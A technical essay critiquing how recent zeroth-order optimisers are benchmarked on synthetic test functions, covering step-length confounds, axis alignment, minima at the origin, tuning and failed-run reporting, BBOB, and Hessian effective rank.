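Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the estimated and true gradients, measures an estimate's accuracy without requiring a step size. On the Quadratic with two-sided differences, it is close to 1/√(1 + d/K), which in 10,000 dimensions is about 0.03 for K = 10 and 0.30 for K = 1,000. A measured value well below this suggests offset noise, rounding or a programming error. A fair comparison evaluates the estimators at the same points, because optimisers that follow different paths encounter different gradients.

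A higher cosine does not guarantee faster progress. In the Levy trap beside the origin, an optimiser with a cosine of 1 goes to the wrong minimum. An experiment by Shu and colleagues shows that the cosine can also rise without any gain in speed. They found that Adam's running average of the gradient estimates was better aligned with the true gradient than single estimates were. By the formula above, an average with decay rate 0.9 is about as accurate as a single estimate from 190 directions, which would raise the cosine from 0.03 to 0.14.

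Yet in the same paper ZO-AdaMM, which is Adam on estimated gradients, was no faster than ZO-RMSProp, which is the same method without the running average of the estimates. This is because averaging spreads each estimate's effect on θ over more steps without changing the total. The estimate gets weights of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081 and so on in successive steps, and these add up to 1. Each step is more accurate, but successive steps partly repeat each other because they reuse the same estimates.

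### What four comparisons ran

Four recent papers introduce optimisers and test them on these functions. Shu and colleagues propose R-AdaZO, a variant of Adam. Qiu and colleagues propose ZoAR, which reuses function values from earlier steps. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Order Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, propose ZOSA, which looks for flat minima. Qiu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation*, propose ZoVH, which estimates curvature as well as slope. Their main experiments all use 10,000 dimensions:

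| Optimiser | Directions per step, K | Radius μ | Starting point | Learning rate | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-AdaZO | 10 | 0.005 | not stated | 0.001 for all methods | 3 |
| ZoAR | 10 | 0.05 | not stated | 0.001 for all methods | 5 |
| ZOSA | 1,000 | 0.001 (baselines 0.005) | standard normal | grid search | 3 |
| ZoVH | 3 | 0.1 | not stated | grid search per function | 10 |

All the convergence curves in the four papers come from sampled directions, and none of the papers reports a comparison in which the optimiser receives the exact or smoothed gradient. Only Fu and colleagues vary K, and they change it together with the dimension, using 100 directions in 1,000 dimensions, 500 in 5,000 and 1,000 in 10,000. The ratio d/K is 10 each time, so the expected cosine stays at 0.30. Their extra experiments therefore test lower-dimensional functions without making the gradient estimates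 more accurate.

The exact runs would have needed almost no computation. Shu and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both computed true gradients to measure cosines, and Qiu, Hong and colleagues used gradient descent to choose the points where they tested their curvature estimates.

The missing starting points are a more serious gap. Shu and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues both state that every method in a comparison had the same initialisation, but neither group specifies it. Qiu and colleagues also mention a shared optimal solution of zero, but this is true of all four functions only if it refers to the minimum value, so it does not help identify the starting point. On the Quadratic and Ackley, the starting point cannot be the origin, because the optimiser would already be at the minimum. On Levy and Rosenbrock, it could be the origin or a point from which plain descent solves the function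 easily.

### Longer steps from a smaller denominator

R-AdaZO differs from ZO-AdaMM in one line. Both keep a running average m of the gradient estimates and a running average v of squares, and both take the step

θ ← θ − η m/√(v + ζ)

where ζ is a tiny constant. ZO-AdaMM updates v with the square of the latest estimate ĝ, and R-AdaZO updates it with the square of m. Shu and colleagues argue that m is less noisy, so v reflects the landscape more accurately.

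On the Quadratic, Rosenbrock and the function that may be either Rastrigin or Levy, R-AdaZO took about 2,700 iterations to match the optimality gap that ZO-RMSProp had reached after 10,000, making it 3.75 times as fast. On Ackley it was 2.5 times as fast.

Longer steps could explain the gain more simply. Suppose the estimates are mostly independent noise with variance s² in each coordinate. The running average m then has variance s²(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁), where β₁ is its decay rate. Shu and colleagues used β₁ = 0.9, which makes the variance s²/19. √v is therefore smaller in R-AdaZO than in ZO-AdaMM by a factor of √19, or 4.36, and each step is 4.36 times as long. Shu and colleagues mention the longer steps as a way for the algorithm to move faster towards the optimum. But raising ZO-AdaMM's learning rate from 0.001 to about 0.0044 would lengthen its steps by the same factor.

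On the Quadratic, we can calculate whether the longer steps could account for the whole gain. Suppose θ starts at a distance of 100 from the minimum, as it does if every coordinate is 1. Under ZO-AdaMM or ZO-RMSProp, √v is about ‖θ‖/√K in each coordinate, so the distance shrinks by about η√K = 0.0032 per step. This is equivalent to plain descent with a step size of 0.00003, about a thirtieth of the best value, so almost any increase would help. With steps 4.36 times as long, and allowing for the extra noise, the distance shrinks about four times as fast, compared with the reported figure of 3.75.

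So a larger learning rate could explain nearly all of the gain on the Quadratic. The lower figure on Ackley is consistent with this, since longer steps also scatter the coordinates further up the sides of the dimples. Calculating the effect there would require the starting point.

The other explanation, that R-AdaZO's v reflects the landscape better, has less support at these settings. Shu and colleagues showed on the Quadratic that its v is closer to the value computed from true gradients. But if all coordinates are equally far from the minimum, the expected v is about 1,000 times too large in ZO-AdaMM and still about 54 times too large in R-AdaZO. Noise makes up 98 per cent of R-AdaZO's v and is the same in every coordinate, so v can carry little information about where the function is steep. Their convergence theorem does not settle the question either, because the advantage it gives R-AdaZO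 comes from the same reduction in v.

A learning-rate search for both methods would show which explanation is right, but Shu and colleagues did not report one. A longer run would also help, because dividing by √v keeps the steps from shrinking near the minimum, so both methods eventually level off. On the Quadratic with K = 10 and a learning rate of 0.001, R-AdaZO, which takes longer steps, should level off at a loss of about 24, and ZO-AdaMM at about 1.3. If step length is the main difference, ZO-AdaMM should overtake R-AdaZO after roughly 30,000 steps.

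### Reusing old function values

ZoAR has two components, an averaged baseline and query reuse. The baseline replaces F(θ) in the one-sided difference with the mean of recent function values. Qiu and colleagues took this idea from reinforcement learning, after proving that the usual Gaussian estimator is a one-step case of REINFORCE, a standard method for training decision policies. With query reuse, each gradient estimate combines the K newest values with those from the previous five steps, making 60 values when K = 10.

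Qiu and colleagues measured ZoAR's eightfold speed-up on the Quadratic and Rosenbrock, and its sixteenfold speed-up on Ackley, under the ZO-AdaMM update rule. Under the R-AdaZO update rule, ZoAR's reuse of old values made almost no difference. ZoHS, a baseline method that averages the last six gradient estimates, also performed like the ordinary estimator under R-AdaZO.

Step length explains this pattern. Averaging over six steps cuts the variance of the estimate sixfold. In ZO-AdaMM, this reduces √v by a factor of √6, so each step is 2.4 times as long. In R-AdaZO, v comes from the running average m, which is already smooth. Six-step averaging lowers its variance by only another 18 per cent, which lengthens the steps by 10 per cent. Qiu and colleagues also found this pattern in an attack on a digit classifier, where the ordinary estimator needed 1.8 times as many iterations as ZoHS under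 ZO-AdaMM, but the same number under R-AdaZO.

The averaged baseline, by contrast, removes the offset noise of one-sided differences. If the directions were Gaussian and θ started at a distance of 100 on the Quadratic, the noise variance would fall by a factor of about 7.25, and the steps under ZO-AdaMM would be 2.7 times as long. Together with query reuse, this would make them 6.6 times as long at the start and 8.0 times as long once the distance had fallen to 80, which is close to the eightfold speed-up that Qiu and colleagues report.

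On Ackley, the same reasoning gives a factor that ranges from small to more than a hundred, depending on how close the coordinates are to whole numbers. Readers therefore cannot check the reported sixteenfold gain without knowing the starting point.

A learning-rate search would probably remove most of the benefit of query reuse, since a larger learning rate lengthens the steps just as well. But it should increase the benefit of the averaged baseline, because the speed of well-tuned descent depends on the noise variance rather than on its square root.

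### Two gradient estimates per step

ZOSA adapts sharpness-aware minimisation, which steers training towards flat minima because they may work better on new data. At each iteration, it estimates the gradient at θ and moves a short way uphill. It then estimates the gradient there with new directions and uses this second estimate to update the original θ. The directions are Rademacher vectors, whose entries are each +1 or −1 at random. ZOSA divides both the uphill move and the update by the standard deviation of the sampled losses, which is roughly proportional to the size of the gradient.

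Fu and colleagues tested ZOSA on the Quadratic, Levy and Rosenbrock functions and on a Cubic function, Σ(|θᵢ|³ + θᵢ²/2), but not on Ackley. On Rosenbrock, they report that ZOSA converged within 10,000 iterations and the other optimisers needed 20,000. ZOSA makes two estimates per step, so with 1,000 directions per estimate it uses 2,002 queries per step, compared with 1,001 for a single one-sided estimate. Over the reported iterations, both total 20,020,000 queries, so ZOSA has no advantage when queries are counted.

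The uphill move is also too small to matter in these experiments. With the published settings, its total length is about 0.03, while θ starts at a length of about 100. The two gradients are therefore nearly the same, and ZOSA behaves like descent with steps of fixed length, except that it estimates every gradient twice. Fu and colleagues report that the second estimate is aligned with the true gradient as well as the first, or better. With equal numbers of directions at almost the same point, there is no obvious reason for the second to be better.

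In their appendix, they acknowledge the doubled query count and compare final losses for the same number of queries. One of the baselines is MeZO, which Malladi and colleagues used to fine-tune language models. It applies plain descent to two-sided estimates.

| Function | MeZO | R-AdaZO | ZOSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | below 0.00001 | 0.079 | 0.016 |
| Cubic | below 0.00001 | 0.080 | 0.025 |
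| Levy | 5,350 | 5,090 | 5,328 |
| Rosenbrock | no value | 9,698 | 10,275 |

Fu and colleagues conclude that ZOSA has the best overall performance, but it does not have the lowest final loss on any of the four functions. Its query budget is also unclear, because the 500 directions and 10,000 steps they list for it come to only half the stated 20,020,000 queries.

The update rules explain the ranking on the Quadratic and Cubic. MeZO's steps shrink with the gradient, so it keeps getting closer to the minimum. R-AdaZO and ZOSA divide by a measure of the gradient's size, which keeps their steps long enough to overshoot. MeZO probably has no value on Rosenbrock because it diverged, which a smaller step size would have prevented.

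On the Rosenbrock function, F begins at about 4 million from a standard normal start. Both final values are within 4 per cent of 9,898, the height of the plateau that descent reaches from the origin, so "convergence" here means reaching roughly that level, not the minimum. Fu and colleagues also report the Hessian norm at the final points, 237 for ZOSA and 302 for R-AdaZO, as evidence that ZOSA finds flatter solutions. But the largest curvature is about 206 on the plateau and 1,802 at the global minimum, so by this measure the plateau is a better solution than the global minimum.

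The Levy results do not fit the standard function, which has a value of about 6,700 at a standard normal starting point. About 44 per cent of the coordinates start in the valley of the global minimum, and nearly all the others move to the shallow local minimum at −0.093. Gradient descent with exact gradients and small steps would therefore finish below 600, but the reported values are all above 5,000. Either the runs were far from converged, or the function was different. The formula in the paper has sin²(πwᵢ₊₁) where the standard one has sin²(πwᵢ + 1), though that may be only a misprint. One run with exact gradients would have revealed the problem.

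### A curvature estimate from twelve points

ZoVH is designed to approximate a Newton step. It takes three new directions per step and keeps the function values from the last four steps, twelve in all. From these it estimates the gradient and the Hessian. It adds λ = 0.1 to the Hessian's diagonal to make it invertible, and multiplies the gradient by the approximate inverse.

Qiu, Hong and colleagues chose the best learning rate for each method on each function, which the R-AdaZO and ZoAR comparisons did not do. In their tests, ZoVH was on average 22 times as fast as the ordinary one-sided estimator and also beat ZoAR and HiZOO, a method that estimates only the diagonal of the Hessian.

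The curvature estimate itself contributes little to the step. ZoVH's step is the gradient estimate divided by λ, minus a correction for curvature. Twelve Gaussian directions in 10,000 dimensions are almost perpendicular to one another, so the correction is only about 4 per cent as long as the first term. Without the correction, ZoVH's step would be ZoAR's gradient estimate multiplied by ten.

Qiu, Hong and colleagues found that their Hessian estimates were 8 times as accurate as those of a standard central-difference estimator on a quadratic and on Rosenbrock in 5,000 dimensions. But with the settings used in the optimisation runs, the error on the Quadratic at a distance of 100 from the minimum is about 30,000 times the size of the true Hessian.

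The factor of ten also affects the tuning. The published grid of step sizes for the Quadratic runs from 0.000005 to 0.0001. If ZoAR used plain descent with this grid, its best step size, about 0.00027, was out of range. ZoVH multiplies every value by ten, so its range included good step sizes. This difference in range alone would make ZoVH about 1.5 times as fast as ZoAR on the Quadratic.

Most of ZoVH's advantage over the ordinary estimator comes from the averaged baseline. With Gaussian directions and μ = 0.1, the offset in the one-sided slopes on the Quadratic is 500, against a typical signal of 100, so the ordinary estimator has 26 times the noise variance it would have without the offset. At the best learning rates in the grid, ZoVH then reduces the loss about 22 times as much per step as the ordinary estimator does. The exact match with the reported average is partly luck, because that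 average covers four functions and whole runs.

An ablation by Qiu, Hong and colleagues supports this explanation. In 5,000 dimensions, they switched the averaged baseline and query reuse on and off separately, and found that the baseline produced most of the gain. Query reuse helped less, as expected when the update rule does not divide by √v. It still helped somewhat, because a mean over only three function values is noisy. Averaging over twelve values instead of three raises the accuracy of three directions from the equivalent of two directions to the equivalent of 2.75.

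## How axis alignment, the position of the minimum and tuning can decide a ranking

An optimiser can win a comparison because of details that have little to do with how hard the test functions are. For example, the valleys may run along the coordinate axes, or the minimum may lie at the origin. The choice of step sizes and the method of counting failed runs can also reverse a ranking.

### Curvature along the coordinate axes

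Adam keeps a separate scale for each parameter, which helps when each parameter has its own curvature. On the quadratic ½(θ₁² + 100θ₂²), the gradient at (1, 1) is (1, 100). Adam's first step moves every coordinate by the learning rate, regardless of the size of its gradient, so the step points directly at the minimum at the origin.

Rotating the trough and the starting point by 45 degrees changes the function to ¼((θ₁ + θ₂)² + 100(θ₁ − θ₂)²) and the start to (0, 1.41), where the gradient is about (−70, 71). Adam again moves both coordinates by the same amount, but this step goes straight across the trough and makes no progress along its floor.

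On the original trough, step sizes of 1 for θ₁ and 0.01 for θ₂ reach the minimum in one step. On the rotated trough, both coordinates have a curvature of 50.5, and no pair of step sizes beats a single shared one. Even the best per-coordinate method therefore needs 231 steps to shrink the error a hundredfold, the same as plain descent. Plain descent needs 231 steps on both troughs because rotating the function by 45 degrees rotates the gradient and the descent path by the same angle.

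A 90-degree rotation would not affect Adam, because it only swaps the axes and reverses one of them. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) compares reordering or reversing the axes with rotating them randomly on a matrix-fitting problem. When the axes were only reordered or reversed, Adam's parameters over the first 40 steps matched the original run to within rounding error. Under random rotations, they differed by up to 91 per cent of their size. Gradient descent's parameters matched in both cases. However, the quality of Adam's final solutions hardly changed on average, because the random starting points had no preferred axes.

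A rotation about the minimiser leaves only the Quadratic unchanged. Ackley's funnel stays the same, but its rows of local minima rotate. Levy is no longer separable, though it stays almost round near its minimum. Rosenbrock keeps its curvatures but loses its chain structure, because each parameter then interacts with nearly all the others instead of just its two neighbours.

When a test rotates the function, it must rotate the starting point too, or it will change more than the axes. For example, randomly rotating only the Rosenbrock function about (1, …, 1) in 10,000 dimensions raises its value at the origin from 9,999 to about 8 million. Even on the Quadratic, the direction of the starting point from the minimum affects Adam's speed. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.001, Adam needs at least about 1,000 steps from (1, …, 1) but about 100,000 from (100, 0, …, 0), although both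 points are 100 units from the minimum.

In the published comparisons with K = 10, rotation would probably change little, because Adam has already lost most of its separate scales to sampling noise. If g is the true gradient, the average squared estimate in coordinate i is

‖g‖²/K + (1 + 1/K) gᵢ²

The first term is the same for every coordinate, so with K = 10 a coordinate stands out only if its squared slope makes up roughly a tenth or more of the squared gradient length. At most ten coordinates can do so at once. Rotation matters more in runs with exact gradients, or with K close to d.

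The sampled directions can have preferred axes too. The ±1 directions that ZOSA uses have them, but Gaussian and unit-sphere directions do not. Averaging Ackley's cosine term over ±1 directions with radius μ multiplies it by cos(2πμ), so a radius of 0.25 removes the ripples completely. After a random rotation in many dimensions, the same perturbations act almost like Gaussian ones and leave 29 per cent of the cosine term. An experimenter could easily mistake this difference for an effect of the optimiser.

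Salomon examined this problem for genetic algorithms before Adam existed, in *Re-evaluating genetic algorithm performance under coordinate rotation of benchmark functions* (1996). Many experiments had suggested that these algorithms could escape millions of local optima. A genetic algorithm with a low mutation rate changes only a few coordinates at a time. On the floor of the original trough, changing θ₁ alone reaches the minimum, but at the point (1, 1) on the floor of the rotated trough, changing one coordinate can lower F by at most 1 per cent.

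The effect can be enormous. *SN-EDA* (2026) compares two methods that fit a normal distribution to their best points and sample new points from it. UMDA fits each coordinate separately, while EMNA also models the correlations between coordinates. In 30 dimensions, after about 300,000 evaluations, the average final errors were:

| Function | UMDA | EMNA |
|---|---|---|
| Sphere | 6 × 10⁻⁷⁵ | 2.8 |
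| Rotated ellipsoid | 562,000 | 4,433 |
| Rotated Rastrigin | 0.8 | 36 |

UMDA kept its lead on the rotated Rastrigin function, probably because the function's underlying quadratic bowl is round, so rotating it creates no correlations between variables. Rotation hurts coordinate-wise methods when the curvature is unequal across directions.

Results on unrotated functions also matter, because real problems can have meaningful axes. In *Hybrid metaheuristics for architectural design optimization under small evaluation and wall-clock budgets*, Ambrosini (2026) tested MERLIN, a method that models correlations between variables. It had the best median on all seven rotated functions in 30 dimensions, but came eighth or ninth out of eleven on a building-design problem, where methods that partly work coordinate by coordinate did best. Ambrosini suggests this happened because the problem was close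 to separable and some of its variables were binary.

An optimiser can also benefit from the parameter axes of a neural network. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024), randomly rotating the whole parameter space made Adam train worse, and rotating within each layer did less damage. ResNet, an image network, was barely affected. An optimiser that does well on an axis-aligned test function may therefore be exploiting a property that some networks share. It is sensible to test it on both the aligned and rotated versions of the function and report the difference.

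In 10,000 dimensions, a full rotation matrix has 100 million entries. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) describes a method that needs less computation, developed for a language model with 125 million parameters. The method shuffles the parameters, arranges them in a three-dimensional block, applies a small rotation along each side, and repeats this. For 10,000 parameters in a 20 × 20 × 25 block, one round takes about 650,000 multiplications. Adam did significantly worse on the language model's loss after such a rotation.

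### A minimum at the origin

Some search methods multiply a candidate's coordinates by a factor below 1. Halving (4, −3) thirteen times, for example, brings it within 0.001 of the origin without using any function values. The Quadratic and Ackley functions have their minimum at the origin, so these methods appear to optimise them very well.

Such rules are easy to recognise. Many methods build a new point from a weighted sum of old points plus differences between points. If the weights add up to 1, shifting the function and all the old points shifts the new point by the same amount. Otherwise, the method's behaviour depends on where the origin is.

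Kůdela (2023), in *The Evolutionary Computation Methods No One Should Use*, tested for this bias. He ran 90 published methods on 13 functions in 30 dimensions, including Rosenbrock and Ackley, then again with every function shifted by a tenth of the search range. Each method had up to 50,000 evaluations per run and 20 runs per function. He divided the error on each shifted function by the error on the original, and called a method biased if the geometric mean of these ratios exceeded 10. By this measure, 47 of the 90 methods were biased.

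Moving the minimum away from the origin can reverse a ranking. On the original Ackley function, the Runge Kutta Optimizer reached Kůdela's error floor of 10⁻⁸, while differential evolution, a much older method, had an error of 1.53. After the shift, their errors were 2.86 and 1.44 respectively. On Rosenbrock, whose minimiser is near the origin but not at it, the Runge Kutta Optimizer's error rose by only 58 per cent.

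Kůdela had already raised the problem in a 2022 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Brno University of Technology, where he works, quotes him as saying that over three years he had described seven methods with the error. The later test suggests that the error was far more common.

Xu, Zhong and Yu (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Benchmark Disposes*, applied nearly the same test in five dimensions to human-designed optimisers from two software libraries and to optimisers written by language models. It flagged 45.8 per cent of the human-designed optimisers and 1.9 per cent of the generated ones. The two groups are not directly comparable, because most of the generated optimisers had won a benchmark-driven search, while the library optimisers ran with default settings. Xu and colleagues think the rate for generated optimisers may be low because the benchmarks used in those searches mostly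 place the minimum away from the centre.

In one test of this idea, a language model wrote and revised optimisers, and a benchmark score determined which programs survived. In ten dimensions, 5 of 20 final programs were biased when the minima were at or near the centre, compared with none of 20 when each run had a random shift. The difference is suggestive but not statistically significant after correction for testing two dimensions. One of the five biased programs owed its success to a bug that left some candidates at the origin. Fixing the bug lowered its score on unshifted functions from 0.80 to 0.44 (higher is better) and left its score on shifted functions at about 0.44.

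Starting from the centre can also be a legitimate choice, because the centre is a good first guess when the minimum could be anywhere in the box. Another of the five programs started there, and moving its start to a random point more than halved its score on shifted functions.

Ambrosini found the largest reversal in a ranking. Harris hawks optimisation came first among eleven methods on eight standard functions in 30 dimensions, with 1,200 evaluations and a mean rank of 1.6. After the functions were randomly shifted and rotated, it came last on every one. Its median on Rastrigin rose from 10.5 to 339.

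This experiment changed position and orientation together. Sroka and Wierzchoń (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis of the Transformation Using a Parameterized CEC 2017 Benchmark*, applied shifts and rotations separately to 29 functions. Shifting generally made the results worse, while rotation alone had no consistent effect. They tested only one algorithm, a variant of the Marine Predators Algorithm, which is on Kůdela's list of biased methods, so a strong response to shifting is unsurprising. Adam would be more sensitive to rotation than to shifting.

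Weight decay, a common option in network training, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. This biases optimisers towards the origin, including those that only add multiples of estimated gradients and would otherwise have no such bias. On Ackley in 10,000 dimensions, a decay coefficient of 0.01 pulls a coordinate at 1 towards zero with a force of 0.01, while the ripples' slope in any coordinate never exceeds 0.002. Plain descent with exact gradients then crosses every barrier and reaches the global minimum. If the minimiser is at (3, …, 3) instead, the same run still ends near the origin, where F is about 9.

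A language model can also exploit a known minimum by recognising the function. In *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers*, Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff (2026) asked Anthropic's Opus 5 to choose points to evaluate on five test functions. On Ackley and Rastrigin, Opus 5 found the exact optimum when choosing one or four points at a time, but no longer did so after the researchers reordered, reversed and stretched the axes and rescaled the values. Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the values seen so far, performed about equally well on both versions.

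Moving the minimiser to a random point in each run, with a different shift for each coordinate, fixes all these cases. Kůdela's shift was the same in every coordinate, which is enough to expose a pull towards the origin. But the minimisers of all four functions have equal coordinates, so a uniform shift keeps them on the line (c, c, …, c), and a search along that line can still solve any of the functions as a one-dimensional problem.

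### Step sizes, failed runs and the horizontal axis

A shared learning rate favours whichever method works best at that value, and giving every method the same short list of learning rates can cause the same problem. *What a Reporting Convention Hides* (Wei, Wang and Ling, 2026) shows this in an audit of optimisers for small simulated quantum circuits with 12 to 72 parameters. One of the optimisers, SPSA, makes a two-sided gradient estimate along a single random direction. For a circuit with p parameters, each step takes 2 evaluations with SPSA and 2p with Adam.

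When SPSA and Adam both used learning rates of 0.1 and 0.3, SPSA needed more evaluations to reach a loss of 0.20. When Wei and colleagues searched six learning rates from 0.03 to 10 and chose the best for that target, SPSA needed fewer evaluations than Adam.

The same audit shows how leaving out failed runs can hide a difference. With the two original learning rates, every Adam run reached 0.20 but some SPSA runs did not. Excluding the failures makes SPSA's median budget use 1.11 times Adam's, with an uncertainty interval that includes 1. Counting each failure as using the full budget raises the ratio to 2.24. The failures were concentrated in the larger circuits, so excluding them left mostly easy cases for SPSA.

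In this example Adam stays ahead either way, but leaving out failed runs can also reverse a ranking. Suppose optimiser A reaches the target in all 20 of its runs, after 1,000 queries each. Optimiser B reaches it in 10 runs, after 800 queries each, and fails in the other 10 after using its budget of 5,000. Averaged over successful runs only, B ranks first, with 800 queries to A's 1,000. If each failure counts as 5,000 queries, B's average rises to 2,900 and A ranks first.

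The choice of target loss reversed the ranking in one comparison. Wei and colleagues compared Adam with quantum natural gradient, which multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a matrix, much as Newton's method does. On one family of circuits, with settings chosen for a loss of 0.01, Adam reached 0.20 first from 68 of 80 starting points, but quantum natural gradient reached 0.01 first from 77 of 80. The lead at 0.01 also depended on assuming that the matrix needs little computation. When that computation was assumed to grow with the square of the number of parameters, Adam nearly always reached 0.01 first as well.

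A plot against steps doesn't show how many queries each step uses. On the Quadratic, for example, extra directions reduce the number of steps but not the number of two-sided queries. Queries are usually the better axis for zeroth-order optimisers, but they don't count the optimiser's own computation. In a test on a concrete shell roof, Ambrosini compared RBFOpt, which fits a model to past results, with CMA-ES. After 418 evaluations, the roof's largest displacement was 1.90 cm with RBFOpt and 2.47 cm with CMA-ES. But those evaluations took RBFOpt its full 15 minutes, and CMA-ES reached 0.70 cm in the same time.

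Having only a few runs per method limits what a statistical test can show. The Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of results, cannot give a two-sided p-value below 0.1 with three runs per method, the number used in the R-AdaZO and ZOSA experiments. With five runs per method, the minimum is 0.008. The small number of runs matters less on the Quadratic in 10,000 dimensions, where well-tuned runs differ by only about 5 per cent. More runs would not make up for a badly chosen learning rate, because all the runs share it.

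Tuning and scoring on the same runs also makes the winning setting look better than it is, because it won partly by luck. Wei and colleagues avoided this by choosing settings on 10 starting points per circuit type and size and scoring them on 20 new ones. Xu and colleagues found that the best of 200 generated programs scored about 0.03 lower on new test runs than on the runs used to select it.

### What COCO and BBOB do differently

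COCO is a software platform for comparing optimisers. Its best-known set of test functions, BBOB, has 24 functions, each in many versions. Each new version changes the minimum value and, in most cases, moves the minimiser to a new random point. Most of the functions are also randomly rotated. Five remain separable, and some of these also appear in rotated form, so a user can see how much a method depends on axis alignment.

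COCO measures runtime, the number of evaluations an optimiser needs to reach each of a series of targets. Evaluations from failed runs count towards the total, as though the user had restarted the optimiser until it succeeded. In the example above, B used 8,000 evaluations in its ten successful runs and 50,000 in its failed ones, so its expected runtime is 5,800 evaluations per success, compared with 1,000 for A.

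The rules also require the same parameter settings on every function, although the settings may depend on the dimension. The results then show what a user can expect on a new problem, rather than how fast a method can be with the separate tuning recommended earlier. Plain descent would do badly under this rule, because a step size that suits Ackley makes it diverge on Rosenbrock.

The position of the minimum can favour some optimisers in BBOB too. Its rotated Rosenbrock function has a random rotation but no random shift, so its minimiser is always √d/2 from the centre in the suite's standard dimensions. In five dimensions that is about 1.1, in a box that extends 5 units each way. Xu and colleagues mention a generated optimiser that exploited this function and one other by sampling near the origin.

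BBOB includes neither Ackley nor Levy. Its standard version goes up to 40 dimensions and its large-scale version up to 640, so anyone working in 10,000 dimensions has to implement its methods themselves. The shifts and the runtime measure take a few lines of code.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

Papers on benchmarks often cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, all optimisers that never evaluate a point twice perform equally well on average over all possible functions on a finite set of points.

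To see why, suppose there are three points, each with the value 0 or 1, which makes eight possible functions. Whichever point an optimiser tries first, four of the eight functions have a 0 there. After it tries another point, it has found a 0 on six of the eight, whichever point it chose. No strategy can do better or worse, because the value at one point gives no information about the others.

The average therefore includes every possible table of values, and almost none of these tables has slopes or valleys. The theorem implies that an optimiser can beat blind search only by exploiting some regularity in the functions. It does not imply that optimisers are equally good on smooth functions, where nearby points have similar values, or that benchmarks are pointless. The usefulness of a benchmark result depends on whether the intended problems share the regularity that the optimiser exploits.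 Smoothness is common in practice, but a minimum at the origin is a regularity only of the test set.

Some researchers deliberately build this regularity into an optimiser. In *Thompson Sampling using Prior-fitted Diffusion Transformers*, Park, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train an optimiser on random functions, some of which mimic Ackley's structure with different coefficients, to measure how much knowing that structure helps. They state this openly, so readers can allow for it.

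### Why simple functions are still useful

In *A Review of Benchmark and Test Functions for Global Optimization Algorithms*, Naser, Al-Bashiti and colleagues (2025) defend synthetic functions as stress tests because the experimenter can control features such as the location of the minimum and the number of local minima. They also warn that relying on a few favourites, such as Sphere, Rosenbrock and Ackley, can inflate claims about performance. Both points apply to every accidental feature described above, since the experimenter can remove it or measure its effect by changing one line of the formula.

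Simple functions are also good at exposing faults. According to *Some Genetic Algorithms Results*, steepest descent with central differences and a good line search needs only 2n + 3 function values on the Sphere in n dimensions, or 63 in 30 dimensions. In the results the paper collects, only one evolutionary algorithm reached three-digit accuracy in 30 dimensions, and it used 40,000 function values. Genetic algorithms did reasonably well on some harder functions with many local minima, so a benchmark of only those functions could have hidden this weakness.

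The tests take almost no compute, and knowing the function exactly makes errors visible, as in Fu and colleagues' Levy results. A similar error in a network experiment could easily look like a difficult training problem.

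## How the curvature of neural network losses differs from that of the test functions

With 30 directions per step, plain descent on a seven-billion-dimensional Quadratic would need about 160 million steps to halve the loss, but evolution strategies can fine-tune language models of that size in a few hundred steps. The usual explanation is that a network's loss has strong curvature in only a few directions, while the Quadratic has the same curvature in all of them.

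### The sampling cost for any Hessian

Over a short enough step, any smooth objective behaves like a quadratic. If g is the gradient, H the Hessian and ĝ the estimate, a step of plain descent changes the objective from F(θ) to about

F(θ) − η g · ĝ + ½η² ĝᵀHĝ

The middle term is progress, and on average g · ĝ equals ‖g‖². The last term is the cost of curvature. To find its average for one Gaussian direction with an accurate slope, rotate the axes so that they line up with the eigenvectors of H, whose curvatures are λᵢ. Then ĝ = (u · g)u and

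ĝᵀHĝ = (u · g)² Σ λᵢuᵢ²

Each product (u · g)²uᵢ² averages ‖g‖² + 2gᵢ², so the whole expression averages ‖g‖² tr(H) + 2gᵀHg. Here tr(H), the trace, is the sum of all the curvatures. Averaging K directions works as it did on the Quadratic and gives

E[ĝᵀHĝ] = (1 + 1/K) gᵀHg + ‖g‖² tr(H)/K

With an exact gradient, the curvature penalty would be gᵀHg, so nearly all the increase from sampling is in the second term. The number of parameters does not appear in that term, and a million perfectly flat directions would add nothing to the penalty, even though the estimate would have a random component along each one.

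The best step size is

η = 1/((1 + 1/K)λ_g + tr(H)/K)

where λ_g = gᵀHg/‖g‖² is the curvature along the gradient. With all 10,000 curvatures equal to 1 and K = 10, this is the familiar 0.001. Now suppose that twenty curvatures are 1 and the other 9,980 are 0.0001. The trace falls from 10,000 to 21, and for a gradient within the twenty steep directions the best step size is 0.31. One step then removes 31 per cent of the loss in those directions, compared with 0.1 per cent on the round bowl.

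The estimate is no more accurate than before, and its angle with the gradient is still about 88 degrees. The step is about ten times as long as the gradient, and nearly all of it is sideways through the flat directions. But this sideways movement cancels only 3 per cent of the step's gain.

When the gradient lies in the steepest directions, the best step size is K/(K + r + 1) divided by the largest curvature, where r is the effective rank. This is the Quadratic's formula with r in place of d. For a given dimension and largest curvature, the trace is greatest when all the curvatures are equal, so the round bowl is the worst case for sampling. The other test functions are not much better:

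| Function in 10,000 dimensions | Effective rank near the minimum | Best step size × largest curvature, K = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 10,000 | 0.0010 |
| Rosenbrock | 5,560 | 0.0018 |
| Levy | 4,500 | 0.0022 |
| Twenty steep directions | 21 | 0.31 |

Ackley belongs near the top of the table because it curves equally in 9,999 directions close to its pointed minimum. Sampling is therefore at a large disadvantage on all four functions.

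A low effective rank does not speed up progress along the flat directions. In the twenty-direction example, once the steep directions have settled, halving the remaining loss takes 1,733 steps even with exact gradients, the same as with a single steep direction. Using K = 10 raises this to about 7,200 steps.

### What researchers have measured in networks

Malladi and colleagues used this argument in 2023 to explain how they could fine-tune language models with a two-sided difference along a single direction per step. Classical bounds on the number of steps grow with d. Malladi and colleagues assumed that a matrix of low effective rank bounds the Hessian from above near the current parameters, and proved a bound in which the effective rank replaces d.

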